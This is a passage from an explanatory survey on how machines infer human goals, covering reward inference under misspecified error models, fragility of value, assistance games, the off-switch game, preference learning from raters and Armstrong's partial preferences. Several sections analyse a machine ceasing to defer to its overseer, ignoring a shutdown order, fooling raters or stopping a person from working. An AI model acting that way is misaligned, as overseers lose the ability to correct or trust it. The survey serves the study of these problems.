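In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, the observer estimated an agent's rewards most accurately when he knew which bias the agent had. His estimates became much worse when he assumed random error instead, and this loss was far greater than the differences in accuracy between biases. For example, when a short-sighted agent took a nearby reward and overlooked a distant one, an observer who assumed random error concluded that the distant one couldn't be much better.

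More observations can make the observer more certain of a wrong answer. If temptation leads someone to choose doughnuts over the café two-thirds of the time, an observer using the noisy-choice formula with *β* set to 1 will infer that doughnuts have a utility about 0.7 higher than the café, however many choices he sees.

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small flaw in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the flaw by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The error in the goals is the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters of the reward function, such as Mara's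 *w*. They also assumed that the correct error model would uniquely identify the true parameters, so the theorems don't address the ambiguities that remain even when the chooser is rational.

The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, as when someone turns a steering wheel. For any set of observations, any assumed error model and any divergence above zero, however small, there is a possible person with these three features:

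- Her behaviour stays within that divergence of the model in every state and for every reward function.
- Each observed action was the one she was most likely to take.
- The observer's estimate of her parameters is wrong by more than half the largest squared distance possible.

The proof constructs this person by changing her probabilities for exactly the actions the observer saw. She might be especially inclined to turn the wheel by 10 degrees, but not by 9.9 or 10.1. Real people are unlikely to be like this, as Hong and colleagues also say.

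The encouraging theorem excludes such people with a smoothness condition. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards by at least some amount *c* everywhere, for both the real person and the assumed model. Then, averaged over the data sets she might produce,

expected squared error ≤ (2/*c*) × divergence,

where the divergence is now an average over the states she actually visits, at her true parameters. A better error model therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error.

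For Mara's choice between A+ and S, with *β* at 1 and *w* between 0 and 1, *c* is about 1.1 for the noisy-choice formula. Suppose her real behaviour is equally smooth, and that she refuses the job 73 per cent of the time when the model, given her true weight, predicts 66 per cent. The divergence is about 0.011, so the theorem limits the typical error in her inferred weight to about 0.14. With plenty of data, the actual error would be about 0.07.

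Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails. But in their experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small flaws in the model didn't produce large errors in the inferred rewards. They don't claim that a machine using those rewards would always act well, because in some environments even a small error in the rewards matters a great deal.

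Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild departures from the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for the inferred function to stay within a chosen distance of the true one under such departures. Their analysis covers the standard models, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational choice. They also examine models of the right type with slightly wrong parameter values.

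Discounting shows how a slightly wrong parameter can matter. Suppose Mara is indifferent between one benefit now and another in ten years. An observer who thinks she discounts by 10 per cent a year will infer that the later benefit is worth 2.9 times as much to her as the earlier one. If she really discounts by 5 per cent, it is worth only 1.7 times as much. Over thirty years, the figures would be 23.6 and 4.7.

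The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that an observer can guarantee very little if behaviour may depart from his model in any way. Hong and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem by adding a condition that rules out the worst departures, so the theorem's value depends on how often people meet that condition. Their experiments suggest that it holds for many familiar biases in simple tasks. Those tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, are not much like Mara's decision about her father, and nobody can check whether she meets the condition without already knowing how she errs.

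Besides misjudging Mara's biases, the observer can make a more basic mistake about which options she had. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper on which departures from its assumptions each standard model can tolerate, cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on this kind of mistake. If Mara never heard about the part-time remote job, the fact that she didn't apply is not evidence about whether she would like it.

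### Priorities instead of weights

All these methods infer a single reward function, but the same statistical approach can be used to infer other structures. Hüyük and colleagues infer several reward functions in order of priority. A lower one matters only when the options are about equally good by all the higher ones. Each reward function has a threshold *ε*, and the model treats differences smaller than *ε* as mostly negligible. If Mara put family first and career second, she would compare two lives by career only when they were about equally good for her family.

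They first tested the method on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated doctors wanted to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above a safe level and, subject to that, to shrink the tumour. After learning from 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment, the method predicted new comparisons with 92.4 per cent accuracy, against 89.1 per cent for a similar method with one reward function. The machine's treatments were preferable to the doctors' own in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 65.7 per cent with one reward function and 75.1 per cent for the best possible treatment. The researchers had built an order of priority into the simulation, so some advantage was to be expected.

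Their second test used records of liver transplants in the United States, with 4,070 patients and about 2.5 million comparisons between patients who might have received a given organ. Under a single reward function, one day of greater need was always worth 1.6 days of extra life from the transplant. The ordered version put need first, so once one patient's need exceeded another's by about 65 days, no difference in benefit could outweigh it.

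That fits how the system works, because the rules offer livers to the sickest patients first and doctors may then turn an offer down. The inferred priorities therefore reflect both the rules and the decisions of many doctors, and may not match what any one doctor wants. Reading them as one doctor's values would be the same mistake as inferring that Miriam fears flu from a vaccination her employer required.

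Thresholds can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose both thresholds are 1, and three options score (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2) on the first and second priorities. The first option usually beats the second, and the second usually beats the third, because their first-priority scores differ by only 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the second priority decides. But the third usually beats the first, because their first-priority scores differ by 1.2, which is above the threshold, so the first priority decides. Tversky designed his five gambles to produce cycles in this way. An observer using this method can therefore represent a person with cyclic preferences, which no single reward function with one threshold could do.

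### Learning what a value means first

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into two steps. In the first, experts compare courses of action on one value at a time, such as sustainability, and say how much better one is than the other. A program uses their answers to learn a reward function for each value. In the second, the program infers from a particular person's behaviour how much weight she gives to each value.

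The method assumes that someone has listed the relevant values and that everyone understands them roughly the same way. It also assumes that the value of a course of action is the sum of the values of its steps, that people combine values by a weighted sum with no negative weights, and that they choose rationally by that sum. It therefore doesn't model systematic error. The expert comparisons add information that the person's behaviour doesn't contain, but the second step is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

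The researchers tested the program on simulated agents in two settings. In one, firefighters balance professionalism against saving as many people as possible at any risk. In the other, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned reward functions ranked pairs of courses of action correctly more than 98 per cent of the time in the first setting and every time in the second. The program also recovered almost exactly the weights that the firefighters gave to their two aims.

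The program was worse at estimating the drivers' weights, even though it predicted their routes almost perfectly. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program's estimates were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so different weights can lead to the same choice of route. The wrong weights would do no harm in that city, but they could if, for instance, a new motorway were quicker but used more fuel. A machine using them would then choose greener routes than the driver wanted.

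For someone like Mara, the first step may be more useful than the second because it would produce separate scales for career and family, which together can represent her incomplete ordering. The second step would assign her a single weight even if she doesn't have one.

### Pursuing a goal that is almost right

A small error in the inferred goals may do little harm when a machine chooses among familiar options, but much more when it searches a huge range of possibilities for the highest-scoring one. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study a machine whose utility function has passed some test of similarity to human utility. They call the machine's function *catastrophic* if pursuing it ever more powerfully drives expected human utility to its lowest possible level. This must happen for any initial probabilities that rule out no possible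 world, and for any method of optimisation.

Two of their theorems concern a finite number of worlds, with utilities between 0 and 1, and a third concerns a continuous range.

| Worlds and human utilities | Test that the machine's utilities pass | When a catastrophic function can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many worlds, not all equally good and none with a utility of 1 | They equal human utilities in all but a set share of worlds | Whenever the share allows even one exception |
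| Finitely many worlds, with at least three different utilities | The same | Whenever the share allows at least one more exception than there are worlds with a utility of 1 |
| Points in a box of any number of dimensions, with continuous utilities that reach both 0 and 1 | They are also continuous and reach both 0 and 1, and the chance that they differ from human utilities by more than a set tolerance is below a set limit | Always, however strict the tolerance and the limit |

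The example for the first theorem is a machine that controls two railway switches, which can leave two trains in four possible states. People value three of the states at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The machine has the same values for the first three but values the crash at 1, so it causes a crash. The proof for a continuous range similarly adds a thin spike to the human utility function at its worst point. The spike can be so thin that a test on randomly chosen worlds has almost no chance of finding it, but a powerful enough optimiser will.

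These theorems prove that catastrophic functions can pass, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the function with the spike as not particularly natural. A model with only a career weight and a family weight couldn't contain such a spike, but a large neural network might.

They suggest designs that optimise less hard, such as *quantilisers*, which choose at random from, say, the best tenth of the available actions. If every action were equally likely at the start and one in a million led to the spike, a quantiliser would take such an action about once in 100,000 choices. This works because the error is rare. It would help much less if the machine weighted its values wrongly against each other, since badly ranked actions could then fill the whole best tenth.

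Their fourth theorem is about that second kind of error. It assumes that human utility depends on a list of attributes, such as career and family, and rises continuously and strictly with each. The possible scores must be bounded. The machine's utility function rises with the same attributes but may trade them off differently. Under these assumptions, some such machine will drive expected human utility down to *η* or below if and only if human utility is *η* or less in at least one world where no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

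Suppose Mara's true weight on career is 0.35 and her four worlds are the only ones available. The worst world a machine of this kind could choose is A+, which she values at 2.05. It would never choose A, which she values at 1.7, because A+ gives her a better career and the same family life. So the machine's knowledge of what she cares about protects her to some extent, even if it has her weight on career wrong.

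Now suppose the machine finds a fifth possibility, a more demanding job abroad that scores 4.5 for career and 0 for family. Mara values it at about 1.6, less than any of the other four. If the machine estimates her weight at below 0.5, it still chooses S+, which is the best world for her. Between 0.5 and two-thirds it chooses A+, and above two-thirds it chooses the demanding job. Whether an error in this estimate matters therefore depends on its size and on which other possibilities the machine can find.

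## Learning goals by asking, deferring and acting together

A machine that might choose the wrong life for Mara because it has misjudged how much weight she gives her career could ask her first. An observer has to wait for her to make revealing choices, but a machine that interacts with her can ask about choices she hasn't faced, and she can do things just to show it what she wants.

### Which question to ask

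Suppose a machine has to choose for Mara between the better-paid job abroad (A+) and staying (S). It treats her weight on career, *w*, as equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A+ is better for her if *w* is above 0.4, so without more information the machine would choose A+.

The machine can ask her one question first. If it asks whether she prefers A to S, her answer shows whether *w* is above or below 0.5, which halves the range. If it asks whether she prefers A+ to S, her answer shows only whether *w* is above 0.4, and the machine already put the probability of that at 75 per cent. The first answer provides 1 bit of information and the second about 0.8.

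But asking about A and S doesn't improve this decision. If Mara says A, the machine chooses A+, as it would have done anyway. If she says S, her weight lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Averaged over that range, A+ and S are equally good, so switching to S gains nothing. Asking about A+ and S raises the expected value of the decision by about 0.06 on Mara's scale, because the machine then switches to S exactly when S is better. A machine built to help should choose questions that improve its decisions, even if it could learn more about her from other questions.

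People don't usually express their wishes as comparisons. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers goals from ordinary conversation. It keeps a list of possible goals written as sentences, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". When the person speaks, a language model role-plays, for each goal, someone who has that goal and estimates how likely they would be to say the same thing. The system then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

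The list also includes an "unspecified" goal, for which the language model simulates a person without being told what she wants. Suppose someone asks for something sweet, and the model gives that remark a probability of 0.03 from a person who wants cocoa, 0.001 from one who wants noodles and 0.01 from one whose goal is unspecified. If all three goals were equally likely beforehand, cocoa now has a probability of 73 per cent, noodles 2 per cent and the unspecified goal 24 per cent. If she had asked for something refreshing, the unspecified goal might have been the most probable, and the system would then have proposed new goals for the list. This partly addresses a common weakness of Bayesian methods, which can't infer a goal that nobody included.

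Ma and colleagues tested the system on a text-based grocery shopping task and on a simulated household robot. Language models also simulated the customers, based on written profiles. If a language model misrepresents how people express their wishes, the same error could affect both the simulated customers and the system's interpretation of them, and these tests wouldn't reveal it.

### Assistance games

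Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined asking, teaching and helping in one model, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward. At each step *t*, the world is in a state *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, the person takes an action *h*<sub>*t*</sub> and the machine takes an action *m*<sub>*t*</sub>. The state and both actions determine the probabilities of the next state. The two players try to maximise

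E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *h*<sub>*t*</sub>, *m*<sub>*t*</sub>; *θ*)],

where *γ* is the discount factor and *θ* stands for whatever determines the person's rewards, such as Mara's *w*. The person knows *θ* from the start. The machine knows only how likely each possible *θ* is, and it learns more from what she does.

In an assistance game, the robot's goal is for the person to get what she wants. If it infers from watching her in the morning that she wants coffee, it makes her some. A program that instead adopted the inferred reward as its own could end up seeking coffee for itself, which would not help her.

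Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, later summarised the approach in three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The third principle leaves the machine to separate people's goals from their mistakes. The game also treats *θ* as fixed, so it can't represent a machine that changes what people want.

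Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*. The robot initially considers every *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips whenever *θ* is above 0.5, and the robot responds by making 90 more. When *θ* is 0.52, those 90 paperclips are worth 46.8 to her, but 50 of each would have been worth 50.

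She would do better to make one of each. Her own output is then worth 0.04 less, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each. If both play this way, she should make one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Teaching gains 5 for someone who values the two products equally, but only about 0.3 on average, because at most values of *θ* one product is clearly better.

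Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if she were alone, so it would misread her if she were trying to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar problem when a person showed a robot around a grid. The robot learned little more than the location of the highest reward from a path that was best for the person. A path designed for teaching went through both high-reward areas and improved the robot's estimate of the rewards. A robot that expects teaching can also go wrong. If someone makes one of each item because she has run out of both, the robot will wrongly infer that she is trying to tell it something.

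Working out how both players should act is difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for *θ*, which turns the game into a single-agent problem of planning under uncertainty. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues used the fact that the person already knows *θ* to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. They also allowed for people who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the person again taught the robot, and the robot did better for her when it interpreted her actions as teaching.

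The machine's actions can also help it learn, because they change the situation in which the person chooses. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a machine that learns someone's rewards while working with her, and proves that some environments are ideal for this learning.

### When deferring pays

Often the most useful question is whether to go ahead with a plan. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, a robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether to switch it off.

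Suppose a plan is worth +4 to Mara with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. If Mara never makes mistakes, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If she decides wrongly at a rate *e*, whichever kind of plan it is, deferring is worth

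0.6 × 4 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 4 × *e* = 2.4 − 4*e*.

Deferring therefore stops being better than acting when *e* reaches 0.4, which is also the chance that the plan is bad. In general, if the plan is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 8*p* − 4 and deferring is worth 4(*p* − *e*), so deferring is better exactly when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that Mara is wrong less often than the machine would be if it went ahead.

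| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 3.92 | 3.96 | 0.01 |

The machine has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. That is sensible if its certainty is justified. But a machine with a wrong model of Mara's mistakes can become very sure of a wrong weight, and it would then stop asking her when it most needed to ask.

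Someone who errs at a constant rate is as likely to approve a disaster as a slightly bad outcome. The model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) has a similar feature, because an irrational person in it always picks the worse option. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon object to this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They model mistakes as the result of random noise instead, so that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. They first made this change in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). With it, they prove that a machine never loses by deferring to a rational person. If the person makes mistakes, a machine that is certain of her utilities never gains by deferring, and an uncertain one gains only in some cases.

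They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned someone's utilities from 30 noisy comparisons and then decided whether to defer. A machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three others, which tracked their uncertainty in different ways, sometimes deferred, and the differences between them were small.

Questions also take up the person's time. When the plan is 90 per cent likely to be good, deferring to a faultless Mara gains 0.4, so the machine shouldn't ask if interrupting her does more harm than that. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role shouldn't penalise a machine for asking.

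The guarantee for rational people also assumes that the person and the machine have the same beliefs. As Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge, Garber and others showed in 2025 that it can fail when their beliefs differ. Mara might stop a good plan because she lacks information the machine has, and to the machine her decision is another kind of error.

An off switch that works only while the machine expects to benefit from it isn't very reassuring. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest giving an order to shut down absolute priority. The machine would compare plans first by whether they comply with the order, and by how well they do its task only when they tie. A large fixed bonus for complying wouldn't be enough, because a machine with enough tasks to finish could always gain more by ignoring the order. They think absolute priority suits shutdown better than it suits a rule like "do not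 kill", which could then forbid every car journey because each has some chance of killing someone. They leave open how to build such a machine.

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10<sup>400</sup>. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. She can see a blueprint of the finished house, but her assistant can't. They both gain a point for each action that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose a point for each one that takes it further away.

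An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method did badly. Most of its early guesses about the house were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of four versions built only 7 per cent of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant would have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

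The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network uses the person's building actions to estimate which block belongs at each position and what she will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to plan by simulating the results of different sequences of actions, much as chess programs do. With the same simulated person, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of building actions she took from 200 to 158.

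An assistant also needs a realistic simulated person to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Those trained to build as well as possible finished over 95 per cent of a house within five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. Those trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly, and the best finished only 18 per cent. Combining imitation with planning gave about the right speed, at 44 per cent. The assistants that had practised with near-perfect builders were the least helpful, which is more evidence that a poor model of human error makes a machine worse at helping people.

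The main comparison used the simulated person that combined imitation with planning. Sixteen real participants also built the same house several times, both alone and with different assistants.

| Assistant | House completed by simulated person and assistant | Simulated person's building actions | Share built by assistant | Real participants' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none | not applicable |
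| Trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | not tested | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

The real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them.

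These results show that a machine can help someone while it is still unsure which of an enormous number of goals she has. But her goal is unusually simple in other ways, because she has a blueprint in front of her that gives a complete ordering of all possible buildings by how few changes each would need to match it. Mara has no such blueprint for her life, and the experiment doesn't test what an assistant should do for someone whose ordering has gaps.

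Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and a large collection of written tasks would provide the goals. One language model would play the user, and another, which could read the task, would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and less reason to fool the user, because the judge would still give it a low score. This relies on a judge that is hard to fool and on written tasks that make clear what counts as success.

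### Raters who must pick a winner

Developers usually train chatbots on comparisons instead, in which people see two answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts these picks, normally with a noisy-choice formula. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this rewards a chatbot for fooling the raters. It also discourages clarifying questions, because raters compare only single answers.

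Another problem is that raters have to pick one of two options, so they can't show that they have no strong preference. In the game with office supplies, a person could show this by making one of each.

Suppose a machine repeatedly makes Mara choose between A and S, and she decides each time using a weight on career that drifts between 0.45 and 0.55. At 0.45, S is worth 2.1 and A is worth 1.9, so she picks S. The next day her weight is 0.55, the values are reversed, and she picks A. As before, a machine that assumes she has one utility function will treat the gap in her preferences as a series of mistakes.

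Benavoli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a rational person with two utility functions settles forced choices in this way. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> be how much better X is than Y for her career and *d*<sub>2</sub> how much better it is for her family. If her weight varies around an average of *t* with a small standard deviation *τ*, she picks X over Y with a probability of about

Φ( [*t* *d*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *t*) *d*<sub>2</sub>] / (*τ* |*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>|) ),

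where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This looks like the choice rule of someone with a single utility function, the weighted average, who makes random mistakes. The difference is that her apparent mistakes are more common when the two scores pull in opposite directions.

For example, suppose *t* is 0.5 and *τ* is 0.1. By the weighted average, A+ is better than both A and S by 0.5. Mara will pick A+ over A almost every time, because it pays better and is otherwise the same, but she will pick it over S only 84 per cent of the time. A learner looking for gaps could use this difference as a clue, but one that assumes equal noise in every comparison will miss it.

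Mara can't rank A+ and S either, but sometimes the ratings will make it look as if she firmly prefers A+. If her weight stays between 0.45 and 0.55, she will pick A+ every time, since it is worth more than S at any weight above 0.4.

The machine may also stop consulting her. Suppose she picks A over S in 11 of 20 comparisons. A learner that keeps only a best estimate will score A slightly above S and predict that she will choose "wrongly" 45 per cent of the time if asked again, so it will book the flight without asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the way developers now collect preferences is "flawed from the start".

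Their proof covers only learners with no uncertainty, and after 20 answers a sensible learner would still be very unsure about A and S. Part of the problem therefore comes from relying on the best estimate rather than from the missing third button. But tracking uncertainty only delays the problem. If her average weight is 0.51, then after enough answers a careful learner will also become sure that A scores slightly higher, and it will stop asking. Her gap remains, but the learner has treated it as noise and averaged it away.

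### Letting raters decline to choose

The obvious remedy is to let people keep both options. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person who has two hidden utility functions and drops one of two options only if the other is better by both. One option scores 9.5 and 3.1, and another scores 9.1 and 8.9, so she keeps both. A third scores 7.3 and 1.8, so she rejects it in favour of the first. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their program recovered both functions, up to changes that preserve the order of the options. However, they gave the program the number of functions in advance, and the simulated person never made a mistake.

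Real people may also keep both options because they can't tell them apart, which calls for one utility function with a threshold rather than two functions. Developers would have to decide what declining to choose costs the rater, since the cost of declining strongly affected how often people reported gaps in the experiments with gambles. A rater who earns the same for declining as for reading two long answers may decline just to save time.

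Another approach keeps the two buttons but looks for signs that raters are using different standards. Suppose half of them put career first and the other half put family first, using the other feature only to break ties. All pick A+ over A, but they split evenly between A and S and between A+ and S. The small-improvement argument applies to these percentages too. A reward model that gives each world a single score would have to give S the same score as both A and A+, which is impossible if A+ scores higher than A.

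Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed *distributional preference learning* in 2023 for cases like this. It estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, and developers can take a wide range as a sign that something hidden is affecting the ratings. They can't tell from the range whether the raters disagree with one another or each rater's own standard drifts, as Mara's does, because both can produce the same percentages.

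Separate ranges also can't represent every disagreement. If each world's score comes independently from its own range, S+ can beat S every time only if the whole range of S+ lies above that of S, and likewise for A+ and A. It follows that either S+ always beats A or A+ always beats S, but these raters split evenly on both pairs. A career function and a family function together fit all their answers.

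### Deferring to someone who can't rank the options

A machine that has learned two utility functions needs a way to decide whether to defer. Benavoli and colleagues give each choice a pair of values, one for each function, and let the machine reject a choice only if another is better. They assume that a person who can't rank a new plan against her present situation will keep what she has.

Suppose Mara is staying with her father, and the machine proposes A, the move abroad. If it defers to her, she stays, because she can't rank A against staying. Acting would give her 3 for career and 1 for family, while deferring gives her 1 and 3. Neither is better on both counts, so the theory lets the machine do either. Benavoli and colleagues say it should then take no action, but this is an extra rule, and without it the machine could send her abroad. The rule also favours her current situation, so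 if she were already abroad, the same machine would leave her there.

Deferring still protects her from plans that are worse than what she has, because she will turn them down. For example, the machine may estimate that a plan is equally likely to raise or cut her pay and will change nothing else. If it defers, she will accept a rise and refuse a cut, so deferring is better than either acting or doing nothing.

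Deferring to a rational person can be worse than acting, even when the machine is uncertain, contrary to the stronger claim by Benavoli and colleagues that it never is. Suppose the machine has found Mara a job near her father. It assigns equal probability to the job being demanding, with scores of 4 for career and 2 for family, and very light, with scores of 0 and 5. The average scores are 2 and 3.5, which beat her present 1 and 3. But Mara knows the employer and so knows which kind of job it is, and she can't rank either kind against her present life. If the machine asks, she will stay as she is, so by its own calculation it should accept the job for her without asking. The proof fails because it compares the career values and the family values separately, as if she could take the better career from one life and the better family from the other.

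The machine faces the problem of opaque sweetening again when it decides whether to accept the job. It already knows that Mara would say no whether the job was demanding or light.

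## Building one ordering from a person's partial preferences

A machine that has learned a career function and a family function for Mara will sometimes face options on which the two disagree. In a research agenda from 2019, Stuart Armstrong proposed building a single utility function for a person out of the many small comparisons she makes in her own mind. The Future of Life Institute, introducing an interview with him, describes this as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the machine does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions it needs. The procedure has five steps:

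1. Collect the comparisons in the person's mental models, which Armstrong calls partial preferences, and note how strongly she holds each.
2. Bring out more of them with short hypothetical questions.
3. Group similar comparisons, and extend each group into a ranking of all possible worlds by that one concern.
4. Put the rankings on a common scale, weight them and add them up.
5. Let her preferences about her own preferences adjust the weights.

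### Why look inside the head?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only a person's behaviour, so Armstrong turns to what the person thinks. When Mara imagines being at the till without her purse and is dismayed, she is comparing that situation with one in which she can pay. Armstrong counts this comparison as a preference.

Armstrong acknowledges that this is still a normative assumption, and someone else might count habits or feelings of pleasure instead. His choice also conflicts with some versions of functionalism, because on his account two people who would act identically in every situation could have different preferences if they picture their options differently.

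The assumption works well for forgotten purses but is harder to apply to feelings that people disown. Someone who wishes she weren't afraid of flying still has a partial preference for staying on the ground, and it isn't clear how much that preference should count. She might want to keep some of her fear of roller coasters, though, since a ride that felt perfectly safe would be dull.

### Asking one short question

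Few of a person's preferences are in her mind at any moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong observes that while writing he is thinking about how to explain his ideas, but he could describe his taste in music as soon as anyone asked. He therefore treats the comparisons a person would make in response to a brief question as preferences, and calls such questions one-step hypotheticals. The question can ask her to imagine that she and her family are in space, but it can't be preceded by a long story that could sway her.

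The limit is there because questions can create preferences. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) supposes that a machine is asking a woman about her violin. It can ask one or perhaps two questions before her attitude to the violin changes, and he regards any later answers as tainted. A commenter asked whether the early answers might be the tainted ones, since people often think better about a subject the longer they spend on it. By the fifth question, she may have remembered why the violin mattered to her, or she may have picked up the questioner's opinion of it, and we can't tell which from the number of questions.

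A short question can set off a long train of thought. Armstrong imagines a fire at Notre-Dame that threatens a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Ten firefighters could save it, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them die. He thinks about the relic's history, the people who would miss it, the risks that firefighters agree to take and how young they probably are. He works out that the expected loss is one life, and decides against sending them in. He counts the simpler judgements that went into this conclusion as partial preferences, but not the conclusion itself, because he didn't find it in any single mental model.

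By that test, Mara's answer to "abroad or at home?" isn't a partial preference either. The procedure would record that she thinks higher pay is better and that her father shouldn't be alone, and the weights would then determine which of the two lives ranks higher.

### Turning a chain into numbers

Armstrong wants to construct a utility function for a person, though he doesn't believe that people have one. He expects a utility function to be stable in an agent that can modify itself, whereas other kinds of goals tend to change. He also expects human preferences to settle before long, and would rather settle them deliberately than let them drift until they happen to stop. Utility functions are easier to move from one agent or situation to another, too.

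The argument from stability is more convincing for cycles than for gaps. Thornley and Petersen showed that an agent that can foresee the offers it will get can keep the gaps in its preferences without ending up worse off, so it needn't rewrite itself to avoid losses. Armstrong himself, in an exchange with Wei Dai about extending preferences to every universe, said he was unsure whether anyone needs to complete partial preferences before combining them.

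In *Toy model piece 1*, Armstrong gives a simple rule for turning one partial preference into numbers. Suppose the preference arranges *n* + 1 worlds in a chain, numbered from 0 for the worst to *n* for the best. World *k* then gets

*U*(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>) = 2*k* − *n*.

A chain of two worlds gets the scores −1 and 1, a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2, and a chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3. Adjacent worlds differ by 2, and the scores in each chain average 0. Any world that the preference doesn't include also gets 0.

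A person's preferences don't always form a chain. Someone might prefer apples to both bananas and peaches but be unable to rank bananas against peaches. Armstrong's general method spaces linked options as evenly as it can, so it gives apples 4/3 and bananas and peaches −2/3 each, which again puts a gap of 2 between apples and each of the others.

Preferences can also form loops. Armstrong's example is someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Brisbane is then at least as nice as Darwin, Sydney is at least as nice as Brisbane, and so on through Melbourne, Adelaide and Perth back to Darwin. By transitivity, every city is at least as nice as every other, so the method treats them all as a single world and gives them the same utility. The person meant that each city is strictly nicer than the one before, but no preorder can express a loop of strict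 preferences.

### Poverty with a safety net

A commenter on the rule imagined someone with two preferences. When everyone's basic needs are met, she thinks more social connection is better. If she lived in extreme poverty, she would rather be in a country with a good safety net. These preferences form two chains with no worlds in common, and the rule gives each chain an average score of 0. The terrible worlds therefore score as high on average as the good ones, and poverty with a safety net ranks above a world where everyone's needs are met but people have little connection.

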